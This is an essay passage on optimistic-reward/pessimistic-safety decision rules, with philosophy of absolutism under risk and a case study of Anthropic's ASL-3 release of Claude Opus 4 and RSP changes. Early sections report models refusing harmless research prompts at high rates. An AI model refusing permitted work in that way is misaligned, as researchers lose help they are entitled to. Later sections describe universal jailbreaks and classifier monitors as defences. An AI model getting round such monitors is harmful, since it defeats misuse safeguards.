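| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, benign refusals more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100%. The added caution had almost no benefit on these prompts. Grok refused every openly harmful request and very few benign ones, so a developer can block clear misuse without heavy over-refusal. The dual-use results are harder to interpret. A protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, so refusing to help design such a protein isn't obviously right.

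None of this measures HC-RLHF itself, and the refusals may not all come from the models' training. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy in a few standard forms, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter around the model. The effect on a researcher whose request is refused is the same whether the refusal comes from training or a filter. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI later found that Claude Fable 5, a model that passes some requests to a weaker one, refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

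The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on which requests are tested. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests in Anthropic's own evaluation. In RefusalBench, the model refused 32.9% of benign prompts. A developer could limit over-refusal as well as harm by setting a second upper bound, on the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refused everything would then fail, but the test would need to include harmless requests from fields where refusals are common, such as protein design.

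## Is the asymmetry rational? Expected utility, two skiers and the value of a test

Many of the failures so far came from bad measurements, such as cost ranges that were too narrow or cost models that missed a harm. The asymmetric rule would face another objection even if every range were correct. Someone who follows it draws optimistic conclusions about reward and pessimistic ones about harm from the same evidence, and expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, allows neither. In this theory, a chooser gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the numbers by probability and picks the option with the highest average. Yet such a chooser can act optimistically about reward and pessimistically about harm even with unbiased beliefs.

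### Optimism as the value of information

Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 every round. Another gives either 0.9 every round or nothing in any round, with equal chance. The uncertain option's expected reward is 0.45 a round, so someone with one round left should take the known one.

With ten rounds left, staying with the known option yields 5. Trying the uncertain option once reveals which kind it is. If it yields 0.9, the chooser keeps it and collects 9. If it yields nothing, the chooser switches and collects 0.5 in each of the other nine rounds, or 4.5 in total. The average of the two totals is 6.75. Over $n$ rounds, the trial yields $0.7n - 0.25$ on average, compared with $0.5n$ for the known option, so it is worthwhile if at least two rounds are left.

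In the 1970s John Gittins showed how to turn this reasoning into a score for each option, the Gittins index. It applies when the options are unrelated and each round counts for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. An option's index is the sure payment per round, $\lambda$, that would leave the chooser indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the option first. Always picking the option with the highest index gives the highest expected total. For the uncertain option above,

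$$0.45 + 0.5\,\gamma\lambda = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{0.45}{1-\gamma/2}.$$

If only the present round counts, $\gamma$ is 0 and the index is the plain average, 0.45. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.82, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 0.89. The more the future matters, the closer the index comes to the optimistic estimate of 0.9, even though the chooser still thinks the option has an even chance of yielding nothing.

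### Pessimism as unequal loss

Pessimism can come from losses that are larger on one side than on the other. Suppose a doctor wants a patient's toxicity close to the limit of 10, because benefit rises with the dose. Each unit below 10 wastes one unit of benefit, and each unit above 10 does 99 units of harm. A slightly higher dose gains 1 per unit if toxicity ends up below the limit and loses 99 if it ends up above. The gains and losses balance when

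$$1 \times P(\text{toxicity} \le 10) = 99 \times P(\text{toxicity} > 10),$$

which means that toxicity stays within the limit with probability 0.99. The doctor should therefore plan for the 99th percentile. If toxicity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the best dose has an average toxicity of about 5.3. With equal losses on both sides, the doctor would aim for 10.

A case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, has the same structure. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Expected utility and the asymmetric rule both favour drug A, although Jill knows it isn't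 the best drug.

One person can be optimistic about goals and pessimistic about safety limits using a single set of probabilities, but only under certain conditions. Optimism makes sense only if a trial reveals the true reward and enough rounds remain to use that information. The asymmetric rule's bonus for uncertainty doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, so it is the same with a thousand rounds left as in the last round, when there is no later round in which to use the information.

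Pessimism about safety limits is rational only if harm above the limit is much worse than an equal amount of lost reward, and if what a dangerous trial reveals doesn't justify the harm it risks. Suppose an untried option earns 2 more units of reward per round than the best certified one, and its risk is equally likely to be 8 or 12, against a limit of 10. If each unit of risk above the limit does 99 units of harm, an unsafe trial does 198. If the trial reveals the option's risk, it is worth making on average whenever more than 98 rounds remain. An expected utility maximiser would then risk crossing the limit to find out, while someone following the asymmetric rule would not, however many rounds remained.

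### One floor, two beliefs

Expected utility theory also requires an agent to use the same probabilities for every purpose. Many algorithms that follow the asymmetric rule don't do this. For example, LAMBDA, from *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), can use different models of the world to estimate reward and cost, as can ActSafe.

Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety don't contradict each other when reward and harm depend on separate facts. The program in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) estimates reward and safety separately. If it assumes that an area has valuable samples and steep ground, both assumptions can be true.

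Problems arise when reward and harm depend on the same fact, as with the floor in the ActSafe discussion. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes and must keep its expected damage at or below 10.

| Route | Reward on a firm floor | Reward on a slippery floor | Damage on a firm floor | Damage on a slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hall | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
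| Ramp | 12 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The asymmetric rule excludes the ramp because it might cause damage of 12, then picks the hall because it might earn 10. If the robot instead used a single probability $p$ that the floor is firm, it would never pick the hall. If $p$ is at least 25%, the ramp's expected damage is no more than 10, and the ramp earns more than the other routes whether or not the floor is firm. If $p$ is below 25%, the ramp is too dangerous, but the hall's expected reward is below 4 and the carpet is better.

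The hall does make sense as an experiment. Suppose $p$ is 20%, ten trips remain and crossing the hall reveals whether the floor is firm or slippery. If it is firm, the robot earns 10 and then uses the ramp nine times, for a total of 118. If it is slippery, the robot earns 2 and returns to the carpet, for a total of 47. The expected total is 61.2, compared with 50 for ten trips over the carpet. So a chooser with one consistent belief would also start with the hall, but for a different reason, and would not take it on the last trip.

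### Maxmin expected utility

Some decision theorists reject the demand for a single set of probabilities. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory in which the chooser has a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible probability distributions and judges each act $a$ by the one that makes it look worst:

$$\max_a\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_p[u(a)].$$

This is *maxmin expected utility*. It accounts for a common preference that expected utility cannot explain. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. Someone who assigns a single probability to each colour in the unknown urn must give at least one colour a chance of 50% or more, and so should be willing to bet on that colour there. Someone who judges each bet by the worst plausible mixture can prefer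 the known urn for both colours. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a similar rule, with a set of world-models in place of the set of distributions.

Maxmin expected utility supports only the pessimistic half of the asymmetric rule. If every belief about the floor is plausible, the worst expected reward is 5 for the carpet and 2 for the hall, so someone who maximizes the worst expected reward and limits damage to 10 takes the carpet.

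The two halves also respond differently to hedging. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that if a chooser is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose a fourth route earns 2 on a firm floor and 10 on a slippery one, the reverse of the hall. A coin toss between the two has an expected reward of 6 on either floor. A maxmin chooser prefers the toss because it raises the worst-case expected reward from 2 to 6. Someone optimistic about reward values each route at 10, so the toss looks worse than either.

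The asymmetric rule favours hedging against damage, although it rejects hedging for reward. Suppose the robot mixes the ramp with a route that causes damage of 12 on a firm floor and 4 on a slippery one. The expected damage is then 8 on either floor, so the mixture is acceptable even though the robot must avoid each route on its own. Aversion to unknown probabilities counts against optimism about reward, so that optimism has to be justified by the value of learning.

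### From a heavy penalty to a hard limit

Unlike a penalty of 99 units of harm, a hard limit holds however large the reward for crossing it. Moral philosophers have long debated a similar idea, *absolutism*, which holds that no amount of good can justify certain acts, such as killing an innocent person. They have found it surprisingly hard to say what an absolutist should do when it is uncertain whether an act is of the prohibited kind.

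Making the penalty infinite doesn't work. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor with three drugs for a disease that is fatal without treatment. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for one, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the third. An infinite penalty multiplied by any of these chances is still infinite, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and, by that measure, the doctor may give any of them.

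The doctor could instead rank the drugs by expected deaths and consider other effects only to break ties. This rule picks the safest drug. But it would also forbid driving to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, because even a tiny risk of death outweighs any lesser good.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) sets out three simpler rules that Jackson and Smith consider in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The first prohibits every act that has any chance of being wrong, which would rule out almost everything. The second prohibits only acts that are certain to be wrong, which would permit almost everything. That leaves the third, which sets a threshold for the risk of acting wrongly, such as a 5% chance of killing an innocent person.

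### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit each of two acts but prohibit doing both. Two skiers are heading down a mountain, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. Someone with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The shooter believes that killing a deliberate attacker is right and that killing someone who doesn't realise the danger is absolutely wrong, but cannot tell which kind either skier is. Each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the threshold, so the shooter ought to shoot each one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold, so the shooter ought not to shoot both.

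If twenty independent acts each carry a 4% risk of serious harm, each passes a 5% limit, but the chance that at least one does serious harm is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or 56%. Risk splitting is therefore a loophole, since anyone who can divide a plan into small enough pieces can get almost any total risk past such a limit.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the dilemma disappears if the limit protects individuals, each of whom can object only to what happens to them. Each skier can object to his own risk of wrongful death, and nobody bears the combined risk. On this view a doctor may give twenty patients one dose each, at a 4% risk per dose, but may not give one patient all twenty doses, because that patient would face the combined 56% risk.

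This is a reasonable answer for many medical risks, but it doesn't settle how to count acts. Lee-Stronach describes a patient who needs three treatments, each with an acceptable risk, although the risk of the whole course is too high. The limit allows the treatments if they count as three acts but not if they count as one. A limit per person also doesn't cap the number of people a policy harms. If each patient faces a 4% risk, a treatment given to a million patients would harm about 40,000 of them.

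Yoaav Isaacs suggested replacing the threshold with knowledge. As Tarsney summarizes the proposal in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a risky act is permissible only if the agent knows that it isn't of the prohibited kind. The puzzle disappears if someone who knows twenty separate facts also knows that all twenty are true. A person who knew that each act was harmless would then know that they all were, which nobody can know when the twenty acts together have a 56% chance of doing harm. So the person doesn't know that each act is harmless, and has to avoid all twenty. Tarsney notes that the proposal is close to a threshold view if knowledge requires a high enough degree of belief. Lee-Stronach reports that Isaacs did not finally endorse it.

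Patrick Hawley proposed removing every combination of acts whose total risk is above the threshold, then choosing among the rest. Lee-Stronach objects with an example in which thirty patients all need treatment and the threshold is a very permissive 95%. Drug A has a 90% chance of suiting each patient, and drug B suits those whom A would harm. The chance that A suits all thirty is only 4%, so giving it to everyone carries a 96% risk of harming somebody. Every other combination is riskier, so Hawley's rule excludes every option, although A is the best drug for each patient.

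Lee-Stronach proves a general result behind this example. No moral theory can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- It prohibits some acts because of their risk, whatever the alternatives are.
- It classes every act as permissible or impermissible.
- It recommends an act that turns out at least as well as every alternative in all circumstances, and better in some.

Lee-Stronach proves this by taking an act that the theory prohibits for its risk and offering it alongside alternatives that are all worse. The third condition then requires an act that the first prohibits. OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid this conflict because their users supply a safe baseline, so at least one option always respects the limit. A doctor whose drugs all exceed the limit has no safe baseline and needs a rule that compares them.

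Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility. One way, which needs no infinite penalty or arbitrary threshold, is to cap the total value of lesser goods. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 10, and any number of headaches adds up to a loss of less than 1. One certain death is then worse than any number of headaches. But a 4% risk of death counts as a loss of only 0.4, so preventing enough headaches can justify it.

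The skier problem remains, though. Twenty such risks add up to an expected loss of 8, while the headaches they prevent still total less than 1, so risks that are each acceptable become unacceptable together. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the defence depends on a principled account of whether people should evaluate single acts or whole sequences.

### Where a threshold could come from

The other common complaint about thresholds is that any particular number is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He regards keeping a promise as better than anything the game could offer, and breaking one as worse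 than any ordinary loss. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

Let $p$ be the probability that he promised. Painting reaches a value of at least 20 only if he promised, and the game only if he didn't, so their probabilities of reaching it are $p$ and $1-p$. Painting therefore dominates when $p$ is at least 50%. The argument supports a threshold, but one far above the 5% that a safety engineer might choose. Tarsney adds that the threshold can fall, even close to zero, when the agent is also very uncertain about other things that affect the options' value.

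Tarsney answers the skiers case by applying the threshold to each choice separately, never to a combination of choices. Shooting both skiers with one bullet still counts as two choices if the shooter could also have shot them separately. If the only possible shot is one bullet for both, it is a single choice and the limit prohibits it. The same shot can therefore be right or wrong depending on an option the shooter doesn't use. Tarsney accepts that this is a serious drawback.

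He also shows how hard it is to set the limit anywhere else. Suppose a person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so, with a 99.996% chance that at least one innocent person dies. It seems that one person may also do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or a thousand times at once by pressing a single button. That is little different from killing ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, which absolutism was supposed to rule out.

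One way to block this argument is a lifetime budget for risk. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not, merely because the second has used up a budget. The idea is less strange for a machine, since SafeOpt's allowed failure rate already covers all the trials in a run together. A 5% budget divided equally among twenty independent acts allows about 0.26% for each. But a budget still leaves open which acts to count together, because a user who starts a new run gets a new budget.

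Even for a single act, a rule that ignores improbable outcomes can give different results depending on how the outcomes are divided. Imagine ten million pills, of which one is poisonous and the rest cure headaches, and a rule that ignores any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The rule permits handing a friend a pill. Now suppose that ten of the pills are poisonous. Martin Smith points out that the rule still permits the act if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, but prohibits it if "the friend is poisoned" counts as one outcome, with a probability of one in a million. He proposes ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal, not because they are improbable. Ten equally abnormal outcomes are no more normal as a group, so it doesn't matter how they are divided.

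### When a free test costs reward

A probability limit can also give free information a negative value. Operations researchers use *chance-constrained programming* to find the plan with the highest reward among those whose probability of failure is within a limit. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which free information has a negative value under this method, and perfect information is worse than partial information.

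Suppose a treatment has a reward of 10 and a 4% risk of serious harm, a harmless alternative has a reward of 5, and the limit on risk is 5%. Without a test, the chooser gives the treatment. A free test has a 10% chance of showing that the risk is 40% and a 90% chance of showing that it is zero, averaging 4%. The test can only lower the reward, because the chooser would still give the treatment after a result of zero but would have to switch to the alternative after a result of 40%, losing 5.

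| Information before choosing | Expected reward | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% |
| Weak test: 2% chance of a 40% risk, otherwise about 3.3% | 9.9 | 3.2% |
| Perfect information | 9.8 | 0% |
| Sharp test: 10% chance of a 40% risk, otherwise zero | 9.5 | 0% |

The weak test is worth −0.1 and perfect information is worth −0.2, so their order matches Blau's.

Expected utility never has this effect on a single chooser. As *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) recalls, David Blackwell proved that blurring the information available before a decision cannot raise a rational player's highest expected utility. The reason is that the player can always ignore a result. Let $v$ be the loss from the harm. Giving the treatment whatever the sharp test shows is worth

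$$0.1\,(10 - 0.4v) + 0.9 \times 10 = 10 - 0.04v,$$

which is the same as giving it without a test, so responding to the result can only help. A chooser under a hard limit isn't free to ignore a bad result.

In the equation, whether the lost reward is a real loss depends on $v$. If $v$ is 50, the treatment without a test is worth 8. With the sharp test, the chooser gets 9.5 and avoids all the harm, so the test is worth 1.5. It seems harmful only if we count the reward and leave out the harm it prevents. If $v$ is 10, the treatment is worth 6 even after a bad result, while the alternative is worth 5, so the limit makes the chooser give up the better option. The loss is real whenever $v$ is below 12.5. Someone who sets a 5% limit because the harm is terrible should therefore want the test, even though reward alone gives them a reason to avoid it. A company that must hold back a model if its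 measured risk is too high may also be tempted to avoid testing.

Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on which side of the limit the option starts on. If the risk rises to 8%, the chooser has to take the alternative and earns 5. A test that finds no risk with probability 80%, and a 40% risk otherwise, raises the expected reward to 9. SafeOpt and ActSafe start by treating most options as unsafe, which gives a reason to look for evidence about safety. That reason disappears if options are permissible until someone shows them to be dangerous.

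### Thirteen years of argument about Blau

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, did not accept that Blau had found a real dilemma. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, they complained that he went from one basic model to hinting at broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) went further than Blau and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that the critics had wrongly analysed an artificial example of their own.

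A defender of probability limits can avoid giving the test a negative value by applying the limit to the whole plan before the test. The plan "give the treatment whatever the result" has a total risk of 4% and is permissible, so the test no longer reduces the reward. But the doctor may then go ahead even after learning that this patient's risk is 40%. Most people who want a limit on risk want it to apply to that patient.

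In 1985 R. Jagannathan instead expressed the problem with a utility function, which made the value of information behave normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that this is a different problem, so the result doesn't refute Blau's example. In his own *Response*, Jagannathan accused LaValle of relying on a misstated result about the form the utility function must take. Nau, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, re-examined the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

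LaValle's main point holds in the treatment example. A utility function gives harm a fixed weight $v$, so the treatment's value falls steadily as its risk rises. Under a 5% limit, a rise from 1% to 4% doesn't affect whether the treatment is allowed, but a rise from 4% to 6% rules it out. No single value of $v$ reproduces that cutoff for every reward. Anyone who wants a true limit has to accept that some tests will reduce reward even though running them carries no penalty, or else require the tests separately.

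### Lost reward or broken limit

The asymmetric rule requires a designer to decide which effects count as reward and which count towards a limit. Expected utility doesn't divide effects this way. The designer's decision can change which action the rule selects, even when the facts stay the same.

Suppose treatment D has a benefit of 10 and causes between 0 and 8 days of sickness, while treatment E has a benefit of 6 and causes exactly one day. If the designer subtracts each sick day from the reward, the rule uses D's optimistic figure of 0 days and picks D, with a reward of 10 against E's 5. If the designer instead sets a limit of five sick days, the rule uses D's pessimistic figure of 8 days, so it excludes D and picks E. An expected utility maximiser who expects four sick days from D and counts each as a loss of one unit values D at 6 and E at 5, however the designer classifies the days.

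The skier case also depends on labels. Twenty people die if the shooter does nothing, but an absolutist counts their deaths as a failure to do good and says that only a wrongful shooting breaks a limit. A limit on all innocent deaths would make it wrong not to shoot. Absolutists can at least give a reason for the distinction, because they think killing is worse than failing to save. As Tarsney describes them, they would not tell one lie even to keep themselves from telling five later.

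The two arguments for the asymmetry give an engineer a way to sort losses. Losses that a trial reveals and that the learner can make up later belong in the reward, where optimism leads to useful experiments. Losses that are very large or permanent belong under a limit. A dull day's driving and a crash are easy to sort this way, but many harms are neither clearly recoverable nor clearly permanent. When a language model refuses a harmless question about protein design, the developer can treat the refusal as a small loss of helpfulness. A patient waiting for a drug that depends on that research might want a limit on refusals. If the developer sets pessimistic limits on both harm and refusals, there may be no model that passes both.

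## Claude Opus 4: safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

AI companies run *dangerous-capability evaluations* to test whether a new language model could do something catastrophic or help a person do it. They run these tests before release because they can't wait to see whether someone uses the model to make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 and could not tell whether it was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards on.

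### What a failed test shows

When a model fails a test, the testers learn only that it failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts they gave it, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. If a model solves a hard problem in 20% of attempts, someone who gives it ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will get one 89% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning or access to specialist software may raise the score further. Testers call the search for a model's best performance *elicitation*. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of changes to its safety policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as repeated attempts, although the company thought a large underestimate unlikely.

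Passing a test can also be misleading, because a model may answer written questions about viruses correctly and still be of little use to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying.

Testers therefore need two kinds of test. A *rule-out evaluation* sets a task that any dangerous model should manage. A model that fails despite good elicitation is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. A *rule-in evaluation* closely resembles the real danger, for example by having novices do laboratory work with the model's help. If the model helps them a great deal, that is good evidence of danger. If it doesn't, the model could still be dangerous, because the trial may have been too small or the novices may have used the model badly.

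A rule-out evaluation also needs a margin below the *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Let $a$ be the measured ability, $e$ the most that better prompting and tools might add, and $g$ the most the model might improve before the next test. The company can rule out the threshold $T$ only if

$$a + e + g < T.$$

The left side is a pessimistic estimate. If $T$ is 100 and the two allowances are 15 each, a model that scores 60 has an estimate of 90 and is clear of the threshold. A score of 75 gives an estimate of 105, so that model is not clear of the threshold even though its measured ability is below 100.

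Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, expressed the margin in *effective compute*, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It called for a sixfold buffer and new tests after every fourfold increase, so a model that only just passed would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at its next test. But Anthropic had no reliable way to measure the buffer, and later admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish it. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. The new rule required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, which left the size of the margin to the company's judgement.

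Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, defines critical capability levels. To leave a safety margin, the company runs early-warning evaluations designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In the framework's first version, the company planned to run these tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. An alert means that the company should prepare its response, not that the model is dangerous.

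### The decision of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Opus 4 came out, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

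The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that reached the threshold. Anthropic explained that it also had to do so if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

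Claude Sonnet 3.7, released a few months earlier, had been far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-3 that it didn't need those safeguards. But it had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed it.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of biology evaluation, including knowledge questions, virology problems with images, attempts to get past the checks on DNA orders, and long sessions in which experts probed the model. The most direct was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score.

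Because a written plan is a long way from a weapon, this trial could not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but the improvement was too large to rule danger out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was also clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of the other weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the threshold, so it stayed under ASL-2. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while still working out whether the model needed those safeguards. The company ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if later tests were reassuring.

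This resembles the asymmetric rule. Anthropic was confident enough in the model's usefulness to release it without waiting for an answer, but it chose the safeguards as if the worst plausible answer were true. The safeguards reduced the harm Opus 4 could cause if it was dangerous, without reducing the uncertainty about what it could do. Suppose an unprotected model might do between 0 and 10 units of harm and the limit is 2. Safeguards that block nine tenths of the harm lower the worst case to 1, so the company can release the model without knowing the true figure. If they block only seven tenths, the worst case is 3, which is over the limit. A company that reasons this way therefore has to be pessimistic about its safeguards as well as its model. Anthropic published no such ranges and no numerical limit, so only the reasoning is similar.

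### What the safeguards do and what they cost

The ASL-3 safeguards mainly target the *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that reliably gets a model past its safeguards on one question after another. Experts had told Anthropic that making these weapons is a long process that often fails, so most of the danger comes from a model helping repeatedly over time. The safeguards do not aim to block every fact that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

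Anthropic's central defence is a set of *Constitutional Classifiers*, language models that monitor conversations as they happen and can cut off an answer. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower systems check conversations afterwards, and a bug bounty programme pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. When someone finds one, a language model generates many variations on it, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them, aiming to fix the problem within days or weeks. Testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before the release.

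Anthropic protects the weights with more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave its systems. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard excludes theft by all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only those working for a state. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with unguarded access, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access.

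The classifiers behind these safeguards sometimes block harmless questions, and Anthropic pays for the extra computing. The company called some mistaken blocks inevitable and the computing cost moderate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) had reported that a research version used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work. Caution was a fairly small burden for Anthropic in this case, which probably made the decision easier.

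### A trial that settled little

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous.

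Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* why such trials are hard to interpret. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 language models or only the internet. The main measure was how many completed a core set of tasks modelled on part of a virologist's work. In the language-model group 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

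Those percentages amount to about four and five people. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without a model. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

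At the bottom of that range, the models made novices less likely to succeed, and at the top, they made success more than two and a half times as likely. An optimist about safety can point to the bottom, but a developer who needs to rule out danger has to consider the top. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, but it doesn't show that the effect was small.

It also concerned models that were already out of date. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies end. SafeOpt's users can assume that a drone's controller stays the same between trials, but an AI company that waits for a slow trial may get a sound answer about a model that few people still use.

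The same difficulty arose with Anthropic's separate threshold for models that could fully automate the work of its junior AI researchers. On February 10, 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought the process behind it was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

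### Version 3.0: from a limit to a report

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The new version removed that commitment. It separated the safety measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did, including keeping the ASL-3 protections, from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone.

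Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had moved slowly. A single company also could not provide some of the protections that later thresholds might require. For example, the research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and says that no one can currently meet it. The zone of ambiguity added to these problems, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to stop.

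In place of the pause, the policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether their benefits justify it. This moves the policy from a hard limit towards weighing benefits against risks, as an expected utility maximiser does.

The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It retains a promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

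### The reward for not finding danger

Another argument for the change is that it reduces the pressure to interpret test results favorably. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If declaring it crossed means switching on classifiers that cost 1 unit, a company can afford to be cautious. If it means a pause that costs 100, the incentive to find the model safe is a hundred times as strong. Staff can act on that incentive without lying. They can ask for one more test after a worrying result but accept a reassuring one at once, or decide that an unclear case is not clear enough. As in Blau's example, a free test can leave the chooser worse off.

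Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of its RSP, argue that a pause rule distorts the company's view of risk without making a pause likely. Removing the penalty for an alarming conclusion, they say, should make it easier to publish one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, report this as one of the company's main justifications and credit Karnofsky with the fullest public defence of it.

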